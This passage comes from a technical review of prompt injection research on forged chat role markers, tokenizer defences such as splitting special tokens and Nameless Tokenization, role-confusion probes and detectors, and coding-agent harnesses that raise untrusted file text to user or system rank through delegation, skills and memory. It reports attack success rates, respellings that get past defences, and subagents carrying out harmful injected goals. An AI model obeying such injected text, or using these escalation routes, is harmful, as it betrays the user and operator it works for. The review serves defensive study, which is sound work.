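The measure again showed almost no effect on Qwen3-8B but a 40-point drop on Llama-3.1. With reserved markers, the probability on Qwen3-8B was above 99% in every selected case. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the measure was at its ceiling, where even a large change in the attack's strength would barely change it.

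The measurement method probably adds to the problem. It starts the tool call for the model and checks only which tool comes next. In a real run, Qwen3-8B reasons first and may decide not to call any tool, and the method does not capture such failures.

Deng's selection of cases does not explain the result. When Zhan and colleagues selected cases the same way, the identity gap grew from 58 to 91 points on Llama-3.1 and from 8 to 13 on Qwen3-8B. They did not test Deng's forged text, which came from an automated search, so some difference between the attacks could still matter. Deng's conclusion about syntax fits Zhan's evidence on Qwen3-8B, where the text of the markers accounts for most of the attack's effect, but it does not extend to the other three model families.

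### Full tasks and hosted models

The gaps were smaller on AgentDojo, which has the stricter test of success. Across 409 pairs of user and attacker tasks, the identity gap was 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 points on Qwen3-32B. In a second set of tests, it was 12.4 points on Llama-3.1 and 14.6 on Seed-OSS-36B for banking tasks.

Much of this decrease reflects the lower success of the whole attack. For Llama-3.1, splitting the markers reduced the success rate by about two thirds on banking tasks, from 19.1% to 6.7%, and by about three fifths on InjecAgent. For Seed-OSS-36B, it reduced the rate by roughly two thirds on both benchmarks.

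Results for Qwen3-8B were less consistent. Splitting the markers lowered attack success from 30.2% to 4.7% on the travel tasks, but only from 23.6% to 18.4% on the banking tasks. The model's small gap on InjecAgent therefore doesn't reliably predict how much splitting would help an operator.

All of Zhan's results come from open-weight models that the researchers ran themselves. Hosted services usually accept only text and encode it with their own software, and some reject the text of a reserved marker. Outside researchers cannot send such a service the same characters in both forms, so they cannot measure its identity gap this way.

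Forged markers can still fool hosted models when they arrive as ordinary text. Edelman and colleagues tested six of these models on AgentDojo's office tasks, using the same requests sent by the actual user as the baseline.

| Model | Injected | From the user | Injected as a share of user rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.7% | 28.6% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2% | 46.9% | 96.3% |
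| GPT-5.4 | 47.8% | 49.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.7% | 66.6% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.2% | 65.5% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.0% | 34.8% | 63.1% |

Claude Opus 5 appears to obey the injected request slightly more often than it obeys the user, but the difference is within the margin of error. These results are compatible with the large identity gaps on open models, because an identity gap measures how much reserved tokens add to a particular attack, and another attack may succeed without them. Edelman's injections also imitated the content of a real conversation, including a user's request, and *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) argues that models infer who is speaking from the style of the text.

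The test conditions favoured the attacker because the injected text reached the model without the changes that applications often make to tool output. AgentDojo normally alters some characters when it packages a tool result. With those changes, the attack still reached 87% of the user's rate on GPT-5.4 but failed on Claude Opus 5. Edelman and colleagues also tested JSON, another common format for tool results, altering line breaks and quotation marks as the format requires. The attack then reached 83% on GPT-5.4 and 84% on Claude Opus 5.

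## Stopping forged markers at the tokenizer

An operator who hosts a model also runs its tokenizer and can use it to stop markers in emails and web pages from reaching the model as reserved tokens. *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* (Willison, 2024) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compares a tokenizer without this protection to a database open to SQL injection.

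Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. A bank's website might build the command "find the balance of the customer named X" by pasting in whatever the visitor typed. Quotation marks show where the name begins and ends, so a visitor who types a quotation mark can end the name early and add their own command. One remedy is escaping, in which the program marks each typed quotation mark as an ordinary character. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* strongly discourages this, because escaping rules differ between databases and can't guarantee protection in every situation. It recommends sending the command first and the name separately, so that the database treats the name as data whatever it contains.

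A role marker serves the same purpose as the quotation mark. Encoding a typed marker as ordinary tokens is similar to escaping, because the marker stays in the text but loses its structural meaning. Unlike escaping, it doesn't change any characters.

### The splitting option and what it misses

Hugging Face's software library has an option for stopping forged markers called split_special_tokens, which is off by default according to Hugging Face's *Utilities for Tokenizers*. Willison tried it on Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, with the thirteen-character marker that opens the model's turn.

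| Splitting option | Tokens for the same thirteen characters |
|---|---|
| Off | 32001 |
| On | 529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989, 29958 |

The single number is the reserved token. The six numbers represent the same marker as ordinary tokens: an opening bracket, a vertical bar, two parts of the word "assistant", another vertical bar and a closing bracket.

The option splits only the tokens that a model's developers have declared special. This label also determines which tokens the library can leave out when it turns the model's output back into text. Developers of agents therefore have a plausible reason to leave the markers around tool calls unlabeled, because the application has to see those markers to detect a tool call. But even with the option on, the tokenizer still turns the text of an unlabeled added token into that single token.

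Zhan and colleagues measured how common this is among the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face. They encoded each added token's text with the option off and on, and looked for tokens that stayed whole both times. They also checked that the token would reach the model if someone wrote its text inside a message. They count markers around tool calls, tool results and written reasoning as tool-protocol tokens. The 400 models use 67 different tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these, which cover 255 of the models, the option leaves 1 to 19 tool-protocol tokens whole. DeepSeek-V3.1 has 13 such tokens and Qwen3 has 6, while Llama-3.1 and gpt-oss have none.

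Zhan and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use these tokens by building a forged block from them alone. The block ends the current tool result and opens a second, fake one. They then measured the identity gap, the part of the attack's success that depends on reserved tokens.

| Model | Identity gap, tool markers only (points) |
|---|---|
| Seed-OSS-36B | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.7 |
| GLM-4.5 | 15.7 |
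| Qwen3-32B | 19.9 |

The fake tool result succeeded 18 to 51 percentage points less often than the forged system message. The option therefore blocks the more dangerous forgery on these models but still allows the weaker one, in the part of the prompt where untrusted content arrives.

In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) audited 256 chat tokenizers and reached a similar figure. An attacker could forge at least one control token on all of them with default settings, and on 56.6% with the option on, including 50 of the 59 Qwen tokenizers but none from Meta, Google or OpenAI. The library's function for applying chat templates also turned typed markers into reserved tokens on 99.6% of the tokenizers. Willison had suggested that this function might handle the problem by itself, though he wanted confirmation.

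Another approach is to reject the text. OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, raises an error by default when it finds the text of a special token. According to a comment in the code (GeneNetwork keeps a copy), such tokens could trick a model. But if an application stops running when it gets this error, an outsider could halt it with a single marker in a web page, much as the test string could stop Claude.

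### How Nameless Tokenization works

An ordinary tokenizer has a table that links the text of each marker to its reserved token, and consults this table before cutting the rest of the text into pieces. The chat template needs the table, but the same table also converts markers that an attacker has typed. Yang and colleagues separate the two uses:

1. They make a copy of the tokenizer and empty its table. The reserved tokens keep their numbers and learned vectors, but no text leads to them any more, which is why the method calls them nameless.
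2. They run the chat template with a placeholder where each message will go. Every marker in the result must then come from the template.
3. They replace these markers directly with the numbers of their reserved tokens.
4. They put the messages in place of the placeholders and encode all the remaining text with the copy from step 1.

If an email contains a marker, the copy encodes it as ordinary tokens, so the model receives every character of the email. The copy also encodes the template's own words, such as "user", together with the text next to them, so the token boundaries stay where they would normally fall. On prompts without an attack, the method produced the same tokens as the standard tokenizer.

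This is closer to OWASP's recommended method than to escaping, because it processes structure and content separately. Mistral AI's *Demystifying Mistral's Instruct Tokenization & Chat Templates* describes a similar design. Mistral's library converts a list of messages directly into token numbers, whereas Hugging Face's first builds a single string, in which a typed marker looks the same as a real one.

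Yang and colleagues tried 16,415 variants of the markers, changing capitals, spaces and Unicode characters. With the standard tokenizer, 27.3% of the variants put a reserved token into the prompt. That share fell to 5.1% with the splitting option on and to zero with Nameless Tokenization.

Zhan and colleagues built a similar encoder and ran into two problems. First, calling the innermost part of the tokenizer directly skips the table and works on the markers, so a quick test would pass, but it drops leading spaces and some accents and returns nothing for emoji. Second, Kimi-K2's five tool markers belong to the basic vocabulary, so ordinary pieces of text can still merge into them after the table is removed. For such models, the encoder has to find the shortest token sequence that spells the text without the forbidden tokens. Such a sequence always exists because the vocabulary has a token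 for every byte.

### Attack rates before and after

Yang and colleagues tested their method on five models: Gemma-4-31B, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-3-8B, Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-oss-20b. The models had to judge whether a text was positive or negative, decide whether one statement followed from another, or answer a question from a passage. At the end of each text, an injected instruction told the model to output a fixed code instead. The instruction was always the same, and only the markers before it changed.

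| Markers before the instruction | Standard tokenizer | Nameless Tokenization |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Misspelled markers | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Forged user message | 99.9% | 92.8% |
| Forged system message | 46.9% | 68.0% |
| Forged tool result | 33.1% | 7.4% |

These are average attack success rates. The last row covers only Ministral and Qwen, whose templates have a tool role. The whole drop in that row comes from Qwen, where the rate fell from 66.2% to 14.5%.

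The method did little against a forged user message. The average rate fell by 7 points, almost entirely because of Ministral, and no other model's rate fell by more than 2 points. Misspelled markers, which never become reserved tokens, worked in 93% of cases with either tokenizer, so in this test they worked almost as well as real ones.

Forged system messages succeeded more often when their markers were encoded as ordinary tokens instead of reserved ones, with the success rate on Llama-3.1-8B rising from 25.7% to 90.9%. With ordinary tokens, the injected instruction stays inside the user's message, which the model is answering, rather than in a separate system message that ends before the model replies.

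The small effect on forged user messages seems to contradict Zhan's results. On Llama-3.1-8B, Zhan and colleagues found a gap of 58 points between reserved and ordinary markers, while Yang and colleagues found a gap of 0.3. This is probably because they injected the text in different places. Zhan and colleagues put it in a tool result, where a model is less likely to follow instructions unless something makes them look like a new message. Yang and colleagues put it in the user's message, where instructions normally belong, and the attack worked in 63.5% of Llama's cases without any markers. Ordinary imitation markers raised this to 99.7%, so reserved tokens could add at most 0.3 points.

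### One sentence in the system message

Yang and colleagues repeated the test, adding one sentence to the system message to tell the model that the user's message was data to process and that it should ignore any instructions inside.

| Model | Plain instruction, no added sentence | Plain instruction, sentence added | Forged user message, sentence added | Forged user message, sentence and Nameless Tokenization |
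|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 58.1% | 0.0% | 8.1% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 4.1% | 98.3% | 50.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3.0% | 0.0% | 99.0% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9% | 65.2% | 45.9% | 41.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.0% | 99.0% | 98.3% | 100.0% |

By itself, the sentence stopped nearly every attack on Gemma and none on gpt-oss. On Llama and Ministral, it stopped the plain instruction but not the forged message, perhaps because these models applied the sentence only to the first message. The tokenizer made the largest difference here, lowering the success of the forged message by half on Llama and by three quarters on Ministral. For the forged tool result on Qwen, the sentence alone lowered the success rate from 66.2% to 53.4%, and the two defences together lowered it to 0.7%.

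An operator should therefore use both and test them on the model they run. The sentence suits a program that classifies or translates documents. A general assistant can't use it in this form, because its users' messages are supposed to contain instructions.

### Why not delete the markers?

Deleting the markers from untrusted text is simpler than changing the tokenizer, and it sometimes works better. Without the added sentence, deletion lowered the success of the forged user message to 74.6%, compared with 92.8% for Nameless Tokenization. Deletion removes both the reserved token and the text that makes the forgery look like a new message, whereas a method that preserves every character leaves that text in place.

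The drawback is that this also damages legitimate text. Yang and colleagues gave the models 200 tasks on blocks of text, such as chat server logs, that contained each model's own markers. The models had to copy the block, name the first marker, count the markers, or replace each one with "REDACTED".

| Treatment of markers | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Standard tokenizer | 8.5% |
| Deleted | 2.2% |
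| Replaced with a placeholder | 23.0% |
| Rewritten in look-alike characters | 24.1% |
| Nameless Tokenization | 59.9% |

The standard tokenizer did badly because a model that tries to copy a marker may output the reserved token and end its own turn. Deleting chat markers may be reasonable for an assistant that summarises customers' emails, since few people outside software development need a model to read them. Such a filter still depends on a list of known strings, and none of the filters affected misspelled markers.

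Splitting seems to do little harm to ordinary use. Zhan and colleagues' encoder changed no tokens in 545 injection-free tool results from AgentDojo. On 57 ordinary AgentDojo tasks, the completion rate was 69.0% with the defence and 64.9% without it, a difference within the noise. The test was too small to detect a loss of less than about 14 percentage points, but a defence that leaves the tokens of ordinary text unchanged is unlikely to do much harm.

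### An attacker who knows about the defence

Once an operator splits every reserved marker, an attacker gains nothing by copying the markers exactly but can still try other spellings. Zhan and colleagues tested such respellings on direct-harm cases from InjecAgent, first using six fixed in advance and then using the best one found by a search.

| Model | No defence | Defence, best of six respellings | Defence, best searched spelling |
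|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0% | 52.8% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% |

The defence lowered the attacker's best result with the six respellings by 45 to 52 points on three of the models and by 11 on Qwen3-8B, but it lowered the result with the best searched spelling by only 1.6 to 12.2 points. The researchers chose each spelling on one set of cases and measured it on another, so lucky selection does not explain these rates. On Qwen3-8B's data-stealing cases, the searched spelling brought the attacker's success rate back to its level without the defence.

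The experiments with swapped vectors indicated that a marker's authority comes more from its learned vector than from its characters. Splitting forged markers into ordinary tokens keeps the reserved vector out of untrusted text, but attackers can still use ordinary tokens whose vectors are close to it. On Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B, the most effective forged spelling used such tokens, which don't have to look like markers. On Qwen3-8B, the most effective spelling was a slightly altered marker.

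A tokenizer can't easily close this gap. It can withhold reserved tokens from untrusted text because legitimate text rarely needs them, but it needs ordinary tokens to encode everything else. A list banning the ordinary tokens closest to the reserved ones would also differ from model to model, and an attacker could switch to the next closest.

The comparison with databases also fails here. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that a database handles commands and data differently, so it cannot run data that arrives separately from the commands. A language model, by contrast, only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

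### What operators and users can do

Splitting is still worth doing for operators who host their own models, because it adds almost no overhead and defeats an attacker who just copies a published chat template. *Token Injection* (2025), a presentation at the Black Hat security conference, showed that reserved tokens in untrusted text can also crash the software that runs a model.

The operator has to apply the defence before the template joins the prompt into one string, while the application still knows which parts are untrusted. Logs of the text can't show whether the defence worked, so operators need to inspect the token IDs. A useful check would include the tool markers that the Hugging Face option misses, and some accented text and emoji.

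People who use a model through a text-only service can't choose how their input is encoded. They can ask the provider whether the service splits or rejects typed markers, and they can filter markers out of untrusted content before sending it. Neither step removes the risk, since imitation markers have worked against hosted models even when encoded as ordinary text.

These users do control the access they give the model. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant that reads email from strangers would then be unable to send money, however convincing the forged message was.

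## Text that imitates a trusted speaker

Imitation markers can still make a model obey a forged message even when the model receives them as ordinary tokens. To explain this, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer who is speaking mainly from how a text sounds and much less from its role marker, which they call role confusion. A request hidden in a web page sounds like something a user would write, so the model treats it as the user's, although the chat template has marked the whole page as a tool result. In terms of the mixture formula, the speaker is another setting that the model infers from the context, and the marker is only part of the evidence.

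### Measuring the perceived role

When a model obeys an injected request, its output cannot show whether it mistook the request for the user's or registered it as tool output and obeyed anyway. Ye and colleagues therefore examined the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a property of the text from these numbers.

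Ordinary conversations would make poor training data for such a probe. User messages differ from tool results in style as well as in their markers, and the probe could learn either difference. Ye and colleagues instead took 250 stretches of web text, each 1,024 tokens long, and placed every one inside the markers for five roles: system, user, the model's private reasoning, its visible reply, and tool output. The words are identical in all five versions, so the probe can tell them apart only by the markers' effect on the activations of the text between them. For a token with activations h, the probe outputs

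P(role r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h + b_s)

where w_r and b_r are learned for each role and the sum runs over all the roles. Ye and colleagues call the probability for the user role "Userness" and the probability for the tool role "Toolness".

They then ran the probes on a conversation about growing tomatoes. The reasoning that gpt-oss-20b had written scored 85% on average for the reasoning role. It scored 83% without any role markers. With the whole conversation inside user markers, it scored 85% for the reasoning role and only 2% for the user role. Style alone produced the signal that the probes had learned from markers, even when the markers contradicted it.

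To simulate a prompt injection, Ye and colleagues took the user messages from 200 conversations and moved them inside tool markers.

| Model | Userness in user markers | Userness in tool markers | Toolness in tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

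If the markers determined the perceived role, Userness would fall to nearly zero inside tool markers. It fell by 3 to 12 percentage points.

### From perceived role to successful attack

In the main test, six OpenAI models complied with harmful requests about 60% of the time when given text forged to resemble a model's own reasoning, and almost never without it. When Ye and colleagues rewrote each forgery in ordinary prose but kept its argument, the success rate on gpt-oss-20b fell from 61% to 10%.

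The probes predicted which attempts would succeed before the model wrote anything. Ye and colleagues sorted 626 original and rewritten attempts on gpt-oss-20b by how strongly the forged text registered as reasoning. The success rate was 9% in the lowest group and 90% in the highest.

They found a similar pattern for ordinary prompt injection, again on gpt-oss-20b. An agent had to summarise a web page that contained a command to leak a file of secrets. The command was always the same, but the text around it varied, sometimes attributing it to the user and sometimes to a tool. Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% where the command had the lowest Userness to 70% where it had the highest. Userness also predicted success among attempts that declared the same source. According to their regression, a rise of ten percentage points in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about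 1.8.

These are correlations, and a change in the surrounding text might also make a command more effective in other ways. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026), from the security company Operant AI, provides an outside check. Gupta and Tembey adapted the probes to measure how strongly injected text registered as a system message, and tried 2,000 attacks on each of two models. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

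| Signal | Model | Successful attacks | Failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived role | Qwen3.6-35B | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Perceived role | Gemma-4-26B | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Attention | Qwen3.6-35B | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Attention | Gemma-4-26B | 0.89 | 0.64 |

The attention signal measures how far the model's attention has shifted away from the user's task. The perceived role tracks success on these two models, but attention tracks it better.

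A probe can also read information that the model does not act on. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell whether a command in a prompt was an instruction to follow or data to process. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes could read this signal in earlier layers than those where changing it affected behavior. Editing it in layers 8 to 16 never changed the model's choice of tool, while the same edit in layers 18 to 22 changed 82 to 98% of choices. High Userness in a middle layer, where Ye and colleagues took their main measurements, is therefore weak evidence by itself about what causes the model's behavior. But when Yu and colleagues weakened the signal in layer 24 during simple attacks, the success rate fell from 46% to 26%, so the perceived role seems to be part of the cause, at least in that model.

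Models can also disobey an instruction after correctly identifying its source. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) describes a reasoning model whose system message contained a secret code and forbade revealing it. When the user asked for pseudocode describing the system message, the model's reasoning mentioned the ban, but its answer included the code. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10% of direct conflicts with the user, although its activations contained a readable signal about the conflict. Better perception of roles would probably not have fixed either problem.

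### Why correct tokenization is not enough

Edelman and colleagues use the term role spoofing for injected text made to look like a message from the user. Their attack on hosted models used fake special tokens, which are plain text that resembles a marker but is correctly encoded by the tokenizer as ordinary tokens. The input still contains everything a model needs to identify the real speaker, but training does not force the model to use that information.

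They demonstrate this with a two-layer transformer simple enough to specify by hand. The first layer records whether a role word, such as "user" or "tool", comes straight after a start marker. The second layer finds the most recent role word that follows a marker in this way. A number, η, sets how much a fake marker counts compared with a real one. The network always identifies the true speaker when η is 0, but when η is 1 it accepts a role word after a fake marker as readily as one after a real marker.

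In a conversation without fake markers, both versions compute identical activations and give the same answers, so training on such conversations cannot favour the safe version. The same network can also be set to ignore markers and infer the speaker from the words typical of each role, which works nearly as well on ordinary conversations.

Existing models seem to mix these methods in different proportions. Edelman and colleagues asked models whether a snippet of a conversation came from a tool result. In some conversations, they combined several messages into one, so that only the content suggested a change of speaker. In others, they filled the messages with random web text and added fake markers. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever fooled by the misleading content but failed on the fake markers, while GPT-5.4 was fooled more often by the content. The results depended on the question's wording,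 so they show only roughly how each model identifies speakers.

An attack that imitates both the content and the markers of a conversation worked on every model tested. One set of tests covered everyday tasks involving email, calendars, documents, bank accounts and climate control. The attacker's task and the user's came from the same pool, so the attacker's request was no more suspicious than the user's. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash carried out the attacker's task in 98.5 to 100% of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was less resistant on AgentDojo, where it followed injected requests almost as often as the user's own.

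Developers already train models to resist injections, but this may only shift a model's reliance from one unreliable cue to another. Small networks that Edelman and colleagues trained on artificial conversations at first inferred the speaker from content. After further training against misleading content, the networks relied on markers instead, and fake markers began to mislead them. The researchers then fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3.5-27B, one against misleading content and the other against fake markers, and tested both on new attacks. The table shows how often each model named the right source.

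| Test | Original model | Trained against misleading content | Trained against fake markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fake markers in Qwen's own format | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fake markers in other formats | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Training a model on both kinds of attack might make it resist both. Edelman and colleagues suspect that more sophisticated forgeries would still get through, because a model can learn to reject the attacks in its training data without learning the rule that would stop all such attacks.

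### Comparing the perceived role with the true one

The software that builds a prompt has access to the true source of every token, so Edelman and colleagues propose a detector that compares each token's source with the role the model assigns to it. A linear probe scores each token in a tool result by how much it resembles something other than tool output, and the detector raises an alarm if any token scores too high. An attacker cannot lower the overall score by surrounding the forgery with harmless text, because the detector uses the highest token score, not the average.

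The researchers first asked the model who had sent a passage. This caught every forgery until they added an instruction telling the model to answer that everything came from a tool. Detection then fell to 0% on Gemma 4 31B and 25% on Qwen3.5-27B, while the probes still caught every case.

Edelman and colleagues trained the probes on about 87,000 artificial conversations made of random tokens, in which only the markers and the order of the turns indicated who was speaking, so the training data needed no examples of attacks. These probes detected over 99% of the forgeries that had fooled the model at least once in eight runs, with no false alarms. The team also trained more than 100 probes per model by Ye's method, which uses single messages instead of conversations, and the best of these did clearly worse.

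The detector adds very little computation, since the model produces the activations anyway, and it leaves the model unchanged. Its main practical limitation is that only whoever runs the model can read its activations, so customers of a hosted service depend on the provider to run the detector. Edelman and colleagues point out that Anthropic already uses linear probes to flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5.

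False alarms could be a larger problem than the tests suggest. The detector raised none on 2,156 clean runs and conversations, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.14%. The rate might also be higher for some harmless documents. For example, a support transcript contains real messages from customers, and a model may mistake these for messages from its own user. The detector would then correctly identify the model's confusion even though there was no attack. If an alarm blocks the document, an outsider could also trigger it on purpose, as with the string that made Claude refuse.

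The detector cannot catch injections that persuade the model without impersonating anyone. Edelman and colleagues also did not test an attacker who searches for text that fools the model but not the probe.

### Style, marker text or reserved vector

Zhan and colleagues found that the encoding of a forged marker made a large difference on three of four model families, even when the text stayed the same. Encoding should hardly matter if models decide who is speaking by style.

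Part of the conflict comes from the choice of models. Ye's probe measurements and Zhan's experiments share only the Qwen3 family, where both point to text as the main influence. The studies also differ in what they measured. Ye probed the text inside a long passage that began with a genuine marker, whereas Zhan and colleagues placed a forged marker shortly before the instruction and counted the model's actions. A marker might strongly affect whether a model obeys the next sentence even if it has little effect on how the model represents a long passage.

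Ye's account seems to understate the role of markers even on gpt-oss. In Chang's experiments on gpt-oss-120b, a plain instruction almost never worked, but adding forged markers made it work about half the time. Substituting look-alike letters removed the whole gain.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested genuine role markers in *Position, Role or Label?*, keeping the wording and position fixed. They placed an operator's rule at the start of a conversation, either in the real system message (the developer message on gpt-oss) or in a user message labelled as the operator's policy. A later message contradicted the rule. In tasks concerning output format, the order of steps or whether to refuse an action, the two gpt-oss models followed the rule 11 to 26 points more often when it was in the real developer message than when it was in the labelled user message.

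In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, however, the labelled user message did better on all 14 models that Laddha and colleagues tested, by 6 to 49 points. The chat templates put the tool descriptions in the system or developer message, so changing the role also moved the rule relative to them, which may explain some of the difference. Across all tasks, the plain-text label beat the real system role on every Qwen model.

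The existing evidence points to different cues for different models:

| Model | Most influential cue | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GLM-4.5, Seed-OSS-36B | Reserved vector | Changing only the encoding of the markers costs the attacker 39 to 66 points (Zhan and colleagues) |
| Qwen3-8B | Marker text | Capitalising one letter per marker costs 39 points, and changing the encoding at most 8 (Zhan and colleagues) |
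| gpt-oss-20b | Style | Text in the style of reasoning registers as reasoning inside user markers (Ye and colleagues) |
| GPT-5.4 | Style | Misleading content fools it more often than fake markers (Edelman and colleagues) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Marker text | Fake markers fool it, and misleading content hardly ever does (Edelman and colleagues) |

The entries for GPT-5.4 and Gemini compare only style and marker text, because outsiders cannot choose how a hosted service encodes its input. The entry for gpt-oss-20b concerns the perceived role, and nobody has measured an identity gap on that model. The answer can also change with a model's settings. With reasoning turned off, Qwen3-8B's identity gap grew larger than the effect of the capital letter.

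A strong enough imitation may also make up for a missing reserved vector. Edelman and colleagues attribute Zhan's lower success with ordinary tokens to the attack's design. Their forgery imitates a longer stretch of conversation, including the model's replies, whereas Zhan's inserts one block with the attacker's instruction. They did not try their forgery on Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 or Seed-OSS-36B, which would be the hardest test of this explanation.

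### An experiment to separate the three

Combining these studies' methods could measure all three cues on one model. The experimenter would put the same request at the same point in a tool result and write it in two styles, one typical of a user and one typical of a document. Each version would be tested after each of three openings: neutral text, an imitation marker in ordinary tokens, and the same marker as a reserved token. All six prompts would have the same number of tokens, as in Zhan's tests. The experimenter would divide each success rate by the rate when the actual user makes the same request, as Edelman and colleagues do.

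The effect of style is then the difference between the two ways of writing the request. Any increase from the neutral opening to the imitation marker is due to the marker's text, and any further increase is due to the reserved vector. The cues may also reinforce each other. For example, an imitation marker might work only before a request that sounds like a user's, and testing each cue separately would miss this.

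Measuring the request's Userness in every run would test Ye's theory more directly. If all three cues work by changing the perceived role, requests with equal Userness should succeed equally often, whichever cue produced it. If requests with reserved markers succeeded more often at the same Userness, that would mean the markers also influence the model in some other way. The experimenter could then lower Userness by editing the activations, as Yu and colleagues did with their role signal, and see which attacks stop working.

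The experiment requires open weights. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b would be good models to start with, because the current evidence points to a different cue for each.

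## Trusted software that gives untrusted text a higher rank

Even a model that identified every speaker correctly would follow an attacker's request if the software around it put that request in a genuine user message. The attacker would not need to fake markers or imitate the user's style, because the software would write the control signal.

### How text gains rank inside an agent

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that prepares the model's input and runs its tool calls. The model keeps no memory between calls, so at every step the harness rebuilds the input from the operator's instructions, the user's messages, notes saved in earlier sessions, tool descriptions and recent tool results, and assigns a role to each piece.

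In *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) traced these pieces in 12 harnesses, including OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. They placed a random string in each suspected source, intercepted the request to the model, and checked which role the string appeared under. Of the 282 sources they confirmed, 183 entered the input at system level, 60 at user level, and only 30 as tool results.

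Outsiders can write some of the text that receives a high rank. The version of Claude Code in the study copied the messages from a project's five most recent code changes into its system-level input, and a stranger who proposes a change also writes its message. Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Cline inserted the names of the project's files at user level. Codex and Claude Code gave a project's instruction file the user role, while six other products gave it the system role.

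Text can also enter at a low rank and come back at a higher one. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, studied this in coding agents, using three levels: tool, user and system. They define an escalation as any case where

level in a later input > level at first entry

Several ordinary features of a harness can cause this:

| Feature | What the harness does | New level of tool text |
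|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Passes a task to a subagent, a separate run of the model with a fresh context | User |
| Persistent goal | Resends an unfinished goal in later turns | User |
| Scheduled task | Sends a stored prompt at a set time | User |
| Skill | Loads an instruction file for one kind of job | System for its description, user for its body |
| Custom subagent | Loads a saved file as the subagent's instructions | System |

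For example, an agent might read a project's setup notes and delegate one of the steps to a subagent. The harness gives the subagent this task as a user message, since the subagent's job is to serve whoever assigned the task. But the request came from the author of the notes, and nothing in the subagent's input shows that.

### What the escalation achieved

He and colleagues tested six harnesses, each with a different model, on 13 harmful goals such as stealing a credential or deleting a database. All the attacker's text started in ordinary project files. For comparison, they tried three existing attacks that stay at tool level, including forged chat markers. They allowed up to ten attempts per goal.

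| Harness | Goals reached, best existing attack | Goals reached, delegation | Success per attempt, delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0 | 13 | 31.7% |
| Gemini CLI | 7 | 13 | 61.7% |
| Qwen Code | 1 | 13 | 61.7% |
| Kimi | 0 | 13 | 64.9% |
| OpenCode | 1 | 13 | 72.5% |
| Codex | 0 | 13 | 100.0% |

Most failed attempts failed because the main agent did not delegate the task, so the text never gained rank. Once the text reached user level, the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time on every harness. Three harnesses can have a second model review each action before it runs, but this did not block any of the 13 attack goals, because the reviewer could mistake the relabelled text for the user's permission.

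In one comparison on Codex, the main agent refused a request to start a server after recognizing that the server would accept commands from outsiders. A subagent running the same model received the request as a user message and started the server. The higher rank may not be the only reason, because the subagent also lacked the surrounding text that might have led it to refuse. But attacks through Codex's persistent goals feature, which returns to the same conversation, also achieved all 13 attack goals, so a fresh context cannot be the whole explanation.

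A high rank does not make a model accept everything. When a custom subagent's instructions openly described the harmful step, the attack achieved none of its 13 goals in Claude Code and all of them in OpenCode. When the instructions only pointed to a separate file containing that step, the attack achieved all 13 in every harness.

Li and colleagues also examined how long planted text lasts. A tool result normally disappears when the session ends, but a note in the user's memory file can load in every later project. They identified 1,761 routes by which text could gain rank, last longer or both, and tested them with harmless instructions, such as adding a greeting to a reply. When the agent ran on GPT-5.5, the text reached its destination on 1,315 routes and changed the agent's behavior on 1,034.

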